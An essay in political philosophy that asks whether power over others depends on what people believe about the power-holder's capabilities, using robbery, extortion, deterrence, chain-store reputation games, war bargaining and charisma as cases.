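# Does power over others depend on what they believe about the power-holder's capabilities?

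## Power over others, capability and belief: the basic notions

In political philosophy and social science, power over others is the ability of a person or institution to affect what other people do, think or can choose. Theorists disagree about how far this ability depends on what people believe. On belief-based accounts, a ruler's power over her subjects consists in, or at least requires, their beliefs about her. On capacity accounts, her power is an ability or a position, and she could have it even if nobody were aware of it.

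A street robbery shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. A robber points a gun at a passer-by and demands his wallet. The gun is either real and loaded or a toy, and the victim either believes it is real or does not. If it is real and the victim believes it is, he hands over the wallet, and nobody doubts that the robber has power over him. If it is a toy and the victim can see that, he walks on, and the robber has little or no power over him unless he is also the stronger man.

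The difficult cases are those in which capability and belief don't match. In a bluff, the gun is a toy but the victim thinks it is real, and he hands over his wallet just as he would to an armed robber. In a disbelieved threat, the gun is real but the victim laughs and keeps walking, although the robber can still shoot him.

Someone who thinks of power as getting people to comply will say that the bluffer had it and the disbelieved robber lacked it, because whether the victim hands over the wallet depends only on what the victim believes. Someone who thinks of power as what you can do to people will say the opposite, because what the robber could do to the victim depends only on the gun. Both are using the ordinary word in a recognisable way. The mixed cases are harder to judge because they are unstable. The bluff fails as soon as the victim looks closely, and the disbelieved robber can convince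 the victim at once by firing into the nearest wall.

Menge (2017), in *The role of power in social explanation*, also uses the example of a robber. This robber shoots well, has a working weapon and is willing to fire, and the victim has good reason to believe all of this. In ordinary life these conditions usually occur together, so people seldom need to ask which of them the power consists in.

### Having power, using it, and what it rests on

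"Power to", the broader notion, is an agent's ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not other people are involved. Examples include the ability to lift fifty pounds or speak German. You can be able to lift fifty pounds without anyone else believing it, so the claim that power depends on belief is only worth discussing for power over others.

Theorists disagree about how power over relates to power to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists some who treat power over as one kind of power to, and others who think the phrases express different concepts that no single theory should try to join. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, takes the first view and holds that if your power over someone is not the power to do, obtain or prevent anything, it isn't power at all. That seems right, and it initially favours the capacity theorist.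 Abilities in general can go unrecognised, so anyone who thinks that power over others cannot needs to explain why. One obvious possible explanation is that the outcome here is what another person does, and people act on what they believe.

Having power also differs from exercising it. A robber sitting at home with a loaded gun is not exercising power over anybody. The political theorist Peter Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of recognising power only when someone visibly uses it. A teacher may fail to control an unruly class one afternoon and still have the standing ability to direct it, as Menge points out. Conversely, a boss whose staff work late only when they feel generous does not have much power over them, however often they stay. The distinction matters here because a belief might be necessary for using power in a certain way without being necessary for having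 it. The failure of the disbelieved robber's threat does not show whether he lacked power or had it and failed to use it by threatening.

Dahl's *The Concept of Power*, the 1957 article that shaped much of the later debate in political science, uses "base" for all the resources that give an agent the ability to affect someone's behaviour. A US president's base with a senator includes patronage, the constitutional veto, influence with voters, and charm. Dahl calls the base "inert, passive", and the president has to exploit it by some means, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. Capability, meaning what the power-holder can in fact do whatever anyone believes about it, requires more than resources. A robber with a gun in a drawer has a resource, but to be capable of shooting someone he has to have the gun with him and know how to fire it. Some resources also seem to depend on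 how other people respond to the power-holder. A president has his veto whether or not a particular senator has heard of it, but it is hard to see how he could have charm if he charmed nobody.

### Two definitions without belief

Dahl's intuitive idea of power is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He arrives at it by comparing two men who give orders to traffic. A man standing on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, and they all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman at a junction does have power over drivers, because they turn when he orders them to, although most would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

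He then turns this into a quantity. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B responds in a given way if A takes a certain step, and *p*₂ the probability that B does so if A does not take it. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and by that means, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so *M* is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98. *M* can also fall below zero, which Dahl calls negative power. For example, a father has negative power over his son if asking him to mow the lawn reliably makes him go swimming instead.

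The other standard definition, which is older, comes from Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Weber defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. Any quality of a person or combination of circumstances might provide that basis.

Neither Dahl nor Weber mentions belief in his definition of power. Weber treats belief as one of many possible bases of power, and it becomes central only in his accounts of legitimate authority and charisma. Dahl says that his power over Jones, a student, rests on his right to fail him, but he doesn't mention that the threat to do so works only if Jones believes he has that right.

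Dahl's and Weber's definitions differ on how the robber's power depends on belief. By Dahl's measure, the bluffer has as much power over the wallet as an armed robber, because the victim responds in the same way. A robber whose threat is disbelieved has none. Weber's phrase about resistance suggests instead that the armed robber has power and the bluffer does not, because only the armed robber can shoot a victim who resists and take the wallet. (On a possible looser reading of Weber, a victim who would rather keep his wallet is already resisting, so the bluffer has power too.) Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, argues that theorists since Weber have conflated power over people with power despite their resistance. The robber example gives some reason to distinguish the two, since belief can be essential for winning compliance but matter little for overcoming resistance.

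### Four claims about power and belief

"Power depends on belief" can mean at least four things.

- The identity claim: having power is nothing more than other people's believing that you have it.
- The necessity claim: nobody has power over others unless those others believe in his or her capabilities.
- The sufficiency claim: if others believe that you are capable, that is enough for you to have power over them, even if they are wrong.
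- The degree claim: other things equal, the more capable others believe you to be, the more power you have.

Writers often make several of these claims together, but the claims need separate treatment because different cases would refute them. The University of Waikato's *The Meaning of Power*, an extract from a 2019 management textbook, states the necessity claim almost word for word: feeling powerful "is not power unless others believe you have that capacity". A few lines earlier, it comes close to the sufficiency claim, suggesting that people might generate power by convincing others that they control something valuable, whether or not they do.

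The identity claim would fail if everyone could be mistaken about who has power, because if power were nothing but people's belief in it, a belief that everyone shared could not be wrong. Lukes and Haglund (2012), in *Power and luck*, take it as obvious that people can be "factually mistaken" about who has power and how much, and Dahl gives a good example. The president of a company announces new policies, and its top officials comply at once. Anyone watching would say that he is in charge. But the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to him beforehand. The staff were wrong about where the policies came from, and their belief that the president was powerful did not make him so. The case is even harder for the identity claim if the president has also forgotten this and thinks the ideas were his own.

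A counterexample to the necessity claim would be an agent who affects what people do or can choose while they have no belief in that agent's capabilities. The disbelieved robber who finally shoots seems to be one. A defender can reply that shooting a man is force and not power, a position supported by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who kept power strictly apart from force and violence. This reply saves the claim by narrowing it, but some cases involve no force. Suppose that a clerk quietly drops a proposal from a committee's agenda before any member has seen it, and the members vote on what is left. They may never have thought about the clerk, but the clerk has still changed what they could choose. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl had overlooked this kind of control over the agenda. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, later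 went further and included power that shapes what people believe and want.

Two less dramatic cases count against the sufficiency claim, even though the bluff is the best example in its favor. In the first, a victim may be certain that the gun is loaded but equally certain that this robber would never fire it, so he refuses to hand over his wallet. In the second, the belief may be enough for one effect but not for another. Menge imagines a robber who forces her victim to sign over the deed to a house. She gets the signature, but even a real gun wouldn't be enough to make her the owner or put her in the house, because other people would have to go along with it and the victim's fear doesn't affect them.

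The degree claim is the most modest of the four and probably the easiest to test. The test is to hold the agent's actual capability fixed, change what people believe about it, and see whether *M* rises. A case in which *M* fell or didn't change would count against the claim. Such cases are easy to imagine. For example, a customer who hears that a salesman can sell anything to anyone may become more wary of buying from him.

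The identity claim more or less implies the necessity and sufficiency claims. Apart from that, one can combine the claims fairly freely. For example, it is consistent to think that bluffs give people real power, that the clerk has power too, and that a reputation for strength usually helps.

### Whose belief, and about what

Most power-holders need other people's help, which the two-person robbery example leaves out. Abizadeh's analysis includes this help by treating social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others. The lone robber is a case with no assistants. Menge gives an example with several, in which an employee fears dismissal by his boss. The boss can dismiss him only because the HR department will stop his pay, the guards will keep him out of the building, and the IT department will close his account.

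So belief can enter in two places. The employee, who is the target, complies because he thinks the boss can fire him. But whether she can in fact fire him depends on her helpers, and what they do depends partly on what they believe about her. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had such followers in mind when he counted a reputation for power as a power in itself. Even if the boss's power rests on what she can really do, as a capacity theorist says, it still depends partly on belief, because her helpers' beliefs partly determine what she can do.

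The necessity claim can therefore hold for helpers even when it fails for targets. Weber describes rulers who, with loyal guards and helpless subjects, are secure enough to drop even the pretence of a right to rule. The subjects' opinion of that right hardly matters to these rulers, but the guards' opinion still does. The beliefs of bystanders can matter too, because a bystander who thinks the robber's gun is a toy may tackle him. The power-holder's own belief matters least. The man commanding traffic to keep right may be sure of a power over it that he does not have, and according to the Waikato extract, people can have power without knowing it.

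The beliefs also differ in what they are about. The victim who is sure that the gun is loaded but also sure that the robber won't use it believes in the robber's ability to shoot but not his willingness. A driver may turn at the policeman's signal because he thinks the policeman can fine him, or because he thinks the policeman has the right to direct traffic, and he could easily believe one without the other. A guard may privately think his ruler is finished and obey anyway because he expects the other guards to obey. If he expects this because he thinks they still believe in the ruler, he is relying on a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe.

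Finally, the belief may be about something other than the power-holder. Suppose a stranger flags down a car and tells the driver that the bridge ahead is out, and she turns back. She does so because of a content belief, which is a belief about the matter under discussion, here the bridge. She probably also has source beliefs, which are beliefs about the speaker, such as that he is honest and has seen the bridge, but she need not believe that he is powerful.

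Showing that an agent affects people through their beliefs does not show that its power depends on their beliefs about its capabilities. Rainer Forst, a German philosopher, holds that all power works through the reasons people accept, a thesis that Besch, in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, judges either trivial or false. Even if Forst is right, the necessity claim does not follow, because those reasons need not concern the power-holder's capabilities. The stranger, for example, changed the driver's route by changing what she believed, though she believed nothing about his power.

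### Causing and constituting

If some power depends on belief, the belief could either be part of what the power consists of or help to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) illustrates this difference with the First World War. The Battle of the Somme was part of the war rather than a cause of it, whereas the Triple Alliance between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, formed decades earlier, helped to cause the war but was not part of it.

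In the bluff, the robber waves the toy, the victim comes to believe that it is a gun, and this belief causes him to hand over the wallet. A stronger robber could have got the wallet without that belief, by taking it by force.

Money looks different. A banknote is money because people take it to be money, and no further fact about the paper could make them right or wrong. The American philosopher John Searle generalises this to social things, which "are only what they are, because we believe that is what they are". On his theory, a president's powers to veto bills and command the army consist in a status that people collectively accept. Their acceptance constitutes the presidency, rather than merely causing it to exist.

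A belief-based account must claim that beliefs constitute power, not merely that they cause it. A capacity theorist can accept that beliefs cause a great deal of power, and even that most rulers would fall tomorrow if everyone stopped believing in them, because a capacity can have causes and conditions. So showing that power vanishes when belief does will not decide between the two accounts, since both predict this in many cases. Timing doesn't reliably separate constitution from causation either. Causes usually come before their effects, but what constitutes something can also come earlier. Part of what makes someone president is an earlier election, and part of what makes a mark a footprint is that a foot made it.

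Even if people constitute a power, it does not follow that their beliefs constitute it. Searle's notion of acceptance includes grudging acknowledgement that one is helpless to change an institution, which does not require believing in its merits. Menge (2020), in *Fictional Expectations and the Ontology of Power*, objects that Searle never explains why people go on accepting a power once it is used against their interests. In Menge's account, people create a ruler's power by acting as if it already existed. They obey and help to enforce her orders as though she could compel them regardless, and because enough of them do so, she can. No single person's opinion makes much difference to this, and the account does not require anyone to be fooled. People can treat money as if its value were stable while knowing that it fluctuates. If a government's power works this way, it depends more on what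 its subjects do than on what they think. A man who believes that the regime is about to collapse but still queues for his permit would support it as much as a loyalist does.

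## Threats, bluffs and force

Belief-based accounts are most plausible for threats. A threat works by changing the target's decision, and people decide based on what they expect to happen, whether or not they are right.

Suppose that an extortionist tells a shopkeeper to pay him $100 or he will smash $1,000 worth of stock. Let *p* be the shopkeeper's probability that the man can and will do this, *H* the harm if he does, and *c* the cost of complying. If the shopkeeper refuses, his expected loss is *p* × *H*. If he pays, he loses *c* for certain. So if he wants to keep his expected loss as small as possible, he complies when

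*p* × *H* > *c*.

With these numbers, he should pay if he thinks the chance that the man will smash the stock is above 10%. At 5%, refusing costs him $50 on average, so he should keep his money. At 20%, it costs him $200, so he should pay.

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg called the threshold *c*/*H* the "critical risk". In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, Casselman retells a real case from Ellsberg's 1959 lectures on coercion. In December 1958 a woman in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face. He could see a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge, and he gave her $3,420. The liquid affected his decision only through how it looked, whatever it actually was.

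The belief-based account is right about this one decision, because everything in the condition, including *H* and *c*, is the target's own estimate, and what the threatener can actually do is not part of it. A man with no gang and no hammer collects his $100 if the shopkeeper's probability is 0.2, while the head of a real gang gets nothing if it is 0.05.

A weak suspicion can be enough, though. At 0.2, the shopkeeper thinks the man is probably bluffing, but he still pays $100 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $1,000. If the threatened harm were worse, he would pay at an even lower probability.

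Like the robber's victim, the shopkeeper has to believe that the extortionist is willing as well as able to smash the stock, so *p* is the chance that he is able multiplied by the chance that he would do it if he were able. Willingness is often harder to convince people of, since carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and comes too late to get him what he wanted. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways around this problem, none of which increases the threatener's ability to do harm. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear to be irrational.

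### How capability comes back in

Actual capability starts to matter once somebody refuses to comply. If a shopkeeper won't pay protection money, a real gang can smash the shop, and the other shopkeepers on the street will hear about it. A bluffer can't carry out the threat, so bluffing is a poor way to run a protection racket, even if it works on the first few shops.

Capability can also matter before the target decides, because it affects what evidence he sees. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 20% chance the man has a gang, and is sure any real gang would carry out the threat. Before paying, he asks for proof. Suppose also that real gangsters can produce convincing proof nine times out of ten, and that bluffers can fake it one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, seeing proof raises his estimate that the man has a gang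 to about 82%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to under 3%. So he pays only if he sees proof.

A real gangster then gets his money 90% of the time and a bluffer 5% of the time. If the shopkeeper would never have handed over $100 unprompted, their power by Dahl's measure is 0.9 and 0.05. The shopkeeper still uses the same rule, which depends only on his own estimates, but the two men's different capabilities cause him to form different estimates. The gap shrinks if proof is hard to give or easy to fake. The bank teller, with a glass in front of him and no time to think, could have tested the threat only by refusing.

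Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, makes a similar point about nuclear war. He analyses the Soviet decision whether to strike first in terms of Soviet payoffs and Soviet expectations of an American attack. These are subjective, he says, but they "clearly depend upon estimates of objective outcomes", such as how much damage the American force could still do after a surprise attack. To change Soviet expectations, an American government will therefore usually have to change its actual weapons, for instance by moving missiles onto submarines.

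A capacity theorist can accept all of this, since she never denied that beliefs help to cause power. Bluffs should worry her more, because they sometimes work, and while they do, the bluffer gets exactly what the real gangster gets.

### Coercion and brute force

Some ways of getting what you want from people don't depend on what they decide. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you by threatening to hurt him. Schelling made this distinction central to the study of war. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose, and who expects to suffer if he refuses.

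In one of his examples, a tank can force its way through traffic no matter what the other drivers want. Someone in an ordinary car who wants to go first can only threaten a collision, and the threat depends on the other driver seeing him, valuing his own car, and being in control of it. The threat has no effect on a runaway lorry with nobody at the wheel.

The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Using jail to keep burglars off the streets is brute force, and it succeeds to the extent that they are locked up. Using jail to frighten people out of burgling is coercion, and it works best when hardly anyone has to go there. The two uses also depend on belief in different ways. A locked cell holds a prisoner even if he is convinced the door is open, but the threat of jail doesn't deter a burglar who is sure nobody will ever catch him.

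Coercion requires a further belief, which the simple condition leaves out. The victim has to think that he will be better off if he complies, or he has no reason to. Let *q* be his probability that the threatener will hurt him even if he does as he is told. The condition then becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 20% chance that the gang will smash his stock if he refuses to pay and a 15% chance that it will do so even if he pays. Paying then reduces his expected loss of stock by only $50, so he should keep his $100. A gang that looks strong but out of control can therefore get less from him than a weaker, more disciplined one. Schelling gives the extreme case, in which the victim expects to die whatever he does, so the threat leaves him no choice to make.

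Brute force doesn't have this problem, but it can only do things that don't need the victim's cooperation. You can knock a man out, but making him walk to jail takes his own effort. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold, which hurts when the man resists and stops hurting when he walks. Force alone can move people, confine them or kill them, but it can't get them to sign a document, reveal a password or do a day's work. So some power doesn't depend at all on the victim's beliefs, but its range is rather narrow.

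Brute force is also rarer in war than it looks. Gunfire that makes soldiers duck or run away coerces them, because they are acting on what they expect to happen if they stay. The same gunfire is closer to brute force for their commander, who isn't frightened but can no longer hold his position. An army's victory may therefore depend on the fears of thousands of individual enemy soldiers, even if the defeated general never changed his mind.

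### Why a secret deterrent deters nobody

Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop someone from acting. Suppose a government is considering seizing an island worth 100 to it, and the defenders have hidden missiles that would inflict losses of 1,000. If the government thinks there is a 2% chance of missiles, its expected loss from them is 20, so it attacks and loses 1,000. If instead there are no missiles but the government thinks there is a 20% chance of them, its expected loss is 200, so it doesn't attack.

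In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country. The Soviets have not yet announced it, so it does nothing to prevent the attack that sets it off. However great the harm, *p* is zero for someone who has never heard of the machine.

Governments still keep some of their strength secret. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, cites an argument that states sometimes hide their alliances so that potential enemies won't take countermeasures, even though this weakens deterrence. In Trager's own model, a state that is determined to fight may behave like one that isn't, to catch the other side unprepared. A state can't use a secret alliance to deter or coerce an enemy that doesn't know about it, but the alliance may be very useful for winning a war because the enemy hasn't prepared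 for it.

### A reputation for toughness

A threatener who expects to deal with many people has a reason to carry out even a threat that costs him money, because the others are watching. Economists found this surprisingly hard to model. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a monopolist such as a chain store faces rivals one after another. Each rival decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the monopolist either gives way or fights, for example by starting a price war.

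A rival gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The monopolist gets 0 for giving way, −1 for fighting, and more than 1 if the rival stays out.

Every rival enters and the monopolist never fights, although you would expect it to fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist will give way, and the last rival, knowing this, will enter. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last one, so the monopolist will give way to that rival too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

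Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the rivals think there is a small probability that the monopolist is tough, meaning it does better by fighting than by giving way even in a single market. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight, because fighting makes it look tough. With *n* rounds left, including the current one, a rival stays out if the probability it assigns to the monopolist being tough is greater than *b*ⁿ.

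The threshold *b*ⁿ comes from working backward from the last round. Only a tough monopolist fights there, so a rival that thinks the monopolist is tough with probability *p* expects *b* − *p* from entering and stays out if *p* is greater than *b*. One round earlier, if *p* is below *b*, an ordinary monopolist gains from a fight only if it makes the last rival willing to stay out, which requires raising *p* to at least *b*. In equilibrium, the ordinary monopolist fights just often enough that a fight raises *p* to exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then *p*/*b*. The rival in that round stays out if this chance is greater than *b*, that is, if *p* is greater than *b*². Each extra round multiplies the threshold by *b*.

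If *b* is 0.5, the threshold is 50% in the last round, 12.5% with three rounds left, and about 0.1% with ten. So with ten rounds left, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist likes fighting is enough to keep a rival out. The threshold is much higher for a rival with more to gain and less to lose. If *b* is 0.9, it is about 35% with ten rounds left.

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which *b* is 0.5 and the rivals initially see a 10% chance that the monopolist is tough. If there are ten rivals, the first seven stay out. No fight occurs, so the rivals learn nothing about the monopolist and still put the chance at 10%. The eighth rival, with three rounds left, finds that low enough to enter. The monopolist has kept seven markets to itself because its rivals thought it might be tough, though it probably isn't.

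"Tough" here means willing to fight. Both kinds of monopolist are able to fight, but only the tough one would want to if just one market were at stake. The rivals' doubt can still be partly about capability. Kreps and Wilson suggest that rivals may be unsure about the monopolist's costs, and a firm with low costs can better afford a price war. But they also suggest that the monopolist may just enjoy being tough.

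The monopolist differs from a robber with a toy gun because the rivals' suspicion that it might like fighting gives it a real reason to fight, while a victim's suspicion can't make a toy gun fire. If one of the first six rivals in the example entered, even an ordinary monopolist would certainly fight, because giving way would show all the later rivals that it was weak. Kreps and Wilson conclude that a monopolist preparing for possible entry, for example by building spare capacity, need not make fighting truly worthwhile in a single market. They say that "the appearance and not the reality" may be what counts, though the monopolist does have to make fighting possible.

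In a companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reach similar results in a different way. In their model, the established firm always loses money by fighting in a single market, but entrants allow for a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. The deterrent effect does not shrink to nothing, however small that chance becomes. Entrants may be wrong about the firm's options as well as its motives, so the model also covers doubts about its ability. As a possible real example, they mention the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee into eastern U.S. markets, where it competed with Maxwell House. Those wars may have been a large part of why Procter & Gamble stayed out of New York.

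Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics. The identity claim is therefore true of reputation, but it doesn't follow that it is true of the power to keep rivals out. A firm with a reputation for cutting its prices but no means of doing so would keep its rivals out only until one of them tried to enter.

In one variant, which Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom, the monopolist can deter rivals even if they all know that it is ordinary rather than tough, provided that this is not common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A rival that is unsure what the others know will expect the monopolist to fight in order to impress them, so it stays out. Deterrence then depends on what each rival believes about the others' beliefs.

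These models deserve some caution. A single retreat destroys the monopolist's reputation for good, which makes the reputation unusually valuable, and Kreps and Wilson admit that this favors their result. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. If the monopolist cares little enough about future profits, it gives way to the first rival that enters, and the threshold goes back up to *b*. The models show that a very small suspicion can be enough to deter people, but they don't show how often it is enough in real markets.

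### When the two sides disagree about their strength

Doubts about the monopolist prevent conflict in the chain-store game, but doubts about strength can lead to war between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20, and the winner takes all $100. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, a peaceful split becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

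When two states disagree about who would win a war, at least one must be wrong, and fighting would harm both. Fearon argues that they don't resolve the disagreement by sharing their private information about their strength because each has a motive to misrepresent it. A state that gets better terms by looking strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

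Sometimes the strong side cannot reveal its strength even if it wants to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. They refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces than Russia had about the Japanese, and its leaders knew how far a decade of reforms had improved their own army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced its strength, and explaining the war plan to convince them might have ruined it.

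The Russians did not believe in Japan's strength, so it got the Japanese very little in the negotiations, but when Japan attacked, that strength brought it victory. This is the case of the disbelieved robber, with states in place of people. It is also hard to describe the case without saying that the Russians were wrong about how strong Japan was.

Fearon points out that war can itself be a way to change such beliefs. A rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. A small group such as the Chechens may fight a war it expects to lose, in order to show how hard it is to subdue.

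Agreement about strength would not be enough to prevent war, however. The historian Geoffrey Blainey suggested that states that agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight each other, but Fearon replies that they can agree on who would win and still misjudge how much the other side is prepared to suffer over the issue. A threat can also work when the threatener does not look stronger than its target. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that the Western powers stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, to make Hungary not worth the risk. They did not have to think that it was stronger than they were, or that a war would hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet Union. In the compliance condition, this means that *p* × *H* was greater than what they stood to gain.

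### The four claims, for threats and for force

For a single threat, the claim that belief in capability is sufficient for power is nearly right. Someone convinced that a threatener can hurt him badly will usually comply, even if that belief is false, as long as he also thinks the threatener is willing to do it and will leave him alone if he gives in. The claim that such belief is necessary holds in a weak form. A target who sees no chance that the threatener could hurt him has no reason to comply with the threat, but one who thinks the threat is probably empty may still comply.

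The degree claim is true of threats mainly in the size of the demands they can support. Once the shopkeeper's probability is above 0.1, raising it further does not make him more likely to hand over $100. It does raise the most he would pay, which is *p* × *H*, or $200 at a probability of 0.2 and $900 at 0.9. Not every kind of capability helps, though. Schelling notes that being thought fully rational and in control of oneself isn't always an advantage, since others might expect such a person to back down.

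The identity claim fails even for threats, because believing that someone will hurt you is not the same as believing that he has power over you. Suppose the shopkeeper has always said that nobody could make him pay protection money, and he and all his neighbours sincerely believe it. When the extortionist arrives with his hammer, the shopkeeper weighs the payment against the harm and pays. So the extortionist could have made him pay at any time, even though nobody believed he could.

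All four claims fail for brute force. A tank goes through a barricade whatever the people behind it think of tanks. A convincing cardboard tank might frighten them into leaving, which would be coercion, but it would not get through if they stayed. The reverse of the degree claim can even be true, since an attacker often does better if his victims underestimate him. The necessity claim is false as a claim about every target of power, unless, like Forst, you refuse to count physical force as power. However, a tank needs a driver who is willing to obey the order to move.

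## Charisma, expertise and status: being thought powerful

If power is ever just a matter of belief, the most likely cases are people like prophets and admired colleagues, whose influence seems to come from how others see them. Someone who makes threats and has real weapons can use them if others don't believe the threats, but a prophet or an admired colleague may have no such fallback.

In 1959 the American social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven divided one person's power over another into five kinds, according to what it rests on. They called these the bases of power, and they described most of them in terms of what the target perceives:

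- Reward power rests on his perception that the agent can reward him.
- Coercive power rests on his perception that she can punish him.
- Legitimate power rests on his perception that she has a right to tell him what to do.
- Expert power rests on his perception that she has some special knowledge.
- Referent power rests on his identification with her, meaning that he feels at one with her or wants to be like her.

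On French and Raven's list, only reward, coercive and expert power involve a belief about what the agent can do. A soldier may obey an officer he considers useless because he accepts her right to command. A teenager may copy a singer's haircut without thinking the singer could do anything for or to him. So even on this list, the claim that power over others requires a belief in the power-holder's capability is false as it stands. Perhaps such power always requires some attitude in the target, but that is a much weaker claim.

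French and Raven defined power as an ability to influence. That ability rests on perceptions, but they did not equate the two. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of research on power in organisations, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) object to any definition that substitutes the sources or effects of power for power itself. They count the five bases among the sources.

Only one of the 23 definitions of power that Sturm and Antonakis collect describes it as perceived control. By their own definition, a powerful person has the discretion and the means to impose her will on others, more than they can impose theirs on her. Discretion is the freedom to act as one chooses, and the means include charisma, expertise, incentives and punishments. This definition leaves out belief, which seems right, but power can still depend on belief, because charisma is a means of getting your way only if people respond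 to it.

Suppose a manager has just received the authority to award bonuses, but her staff haven't heard. By French and Raven's description, she has no new reward power yet, because nobody perceives any. That seems odd, since she could change it by sending one email. If power is an ability to influence people, it should include the influence she could have by first telling them what she can do. A manager without the authority could send the same email, and it would work until the bonuses failed to arrive. The staff's perception explains why they work late this week under either manager, but whether they still do so next year probably also depends on whether they get the bonuses.

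Expert power can last much longer without real expertise. Suppose a man with no medical training puts on a white coat and prescribes pills. His patients take them just as they would take a real doctor's, so by Dahl's measure he has as much power over what they swallow as a real doctor has. He can't cure them, but how soon they notice depends on the illness. Most colds clear up by themselves, so he will seem to succeed if he treats colds, but he will soon be found out if he sets broken legs. A reputation for expertise is weak evidence of expertise wherever people can't easily judge advice by its results, whether the adviser is a doctor, an investment manager or an AI system.

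Bystanders at a roadside accident may ignore a doctor's instructions if they don't believe she is a doctor. She can still stop an unconscious man's bleeding, because that doesn't depend on what he believes about her.

### Charisma and proof

Weber's account of charisma is harder for a capacity theorist to deal with. He uses the word for a quality that sets someone apart, so that others treat him as having supernatural or at least exceptional powers and follow him as a leader. His examples include prophets, war heroes, shamans, and berserkers, who fought in a frenzy. Weber writes that "what is alone important is how the individual is actually regarded" by his followers, so the definition doesn't require the powers to be real.

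This is a claim about authority, which Weber defines roughly as the ongoing probability that a group will obey your commands. He excludes many other ways of affecting people, such as a monopolist's ability to dictate terms to customers. He also accepts that people often obey out of self-interest or helplessness, without believing in anyone's right to rule. So at most, charisma supports a belief-based account of one kind of authority.

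Weber seems slightly uneasy even about that. He says he can't classify Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic with complete certainty, because Smith may have been "a very sophisticated type of deliberate swindler". But if only the followers' view matters, a swindler should count as fully as a sincere prophet, since his followers see him the same way. Weber then adds that sociology must treat all these figures alike, which fits his definition better. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) develops Weber's emphasis on followers, arguing that charismatic authority is a social status that comes more from their recognition than from the leader's magnetism.

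Followers can't see it that way, though, because they think they are recognising a gift the leader already had. Weber points out that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on what the masses thought of him, and that charismatic leaders treat anyone who ignores them as failing in a duty. A prophet would probably lose his disciples if they decided that his gift consisted in their believing in it, whereas money keeps its value even among people who know it is valuable only because everyone accepts it. So if the identity claim were true of charisma, charisma would work mainly on people who thought the claim was false.

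Weber says that followers recognize a charismatic leader freely, but on the basis of some sign or proof, originally a miracle. If the leader goes without success for long, "above all if his leadership fails to benefit his followers", his authority will probably disappear. In imperial China, the emperor was held responsible for droughts, floods and unlucky events in the sky as well as for defeats in war. People took these misfortunes as signs that he lacked the necessary virtue, and he had to do public penance and might have to abdicate.

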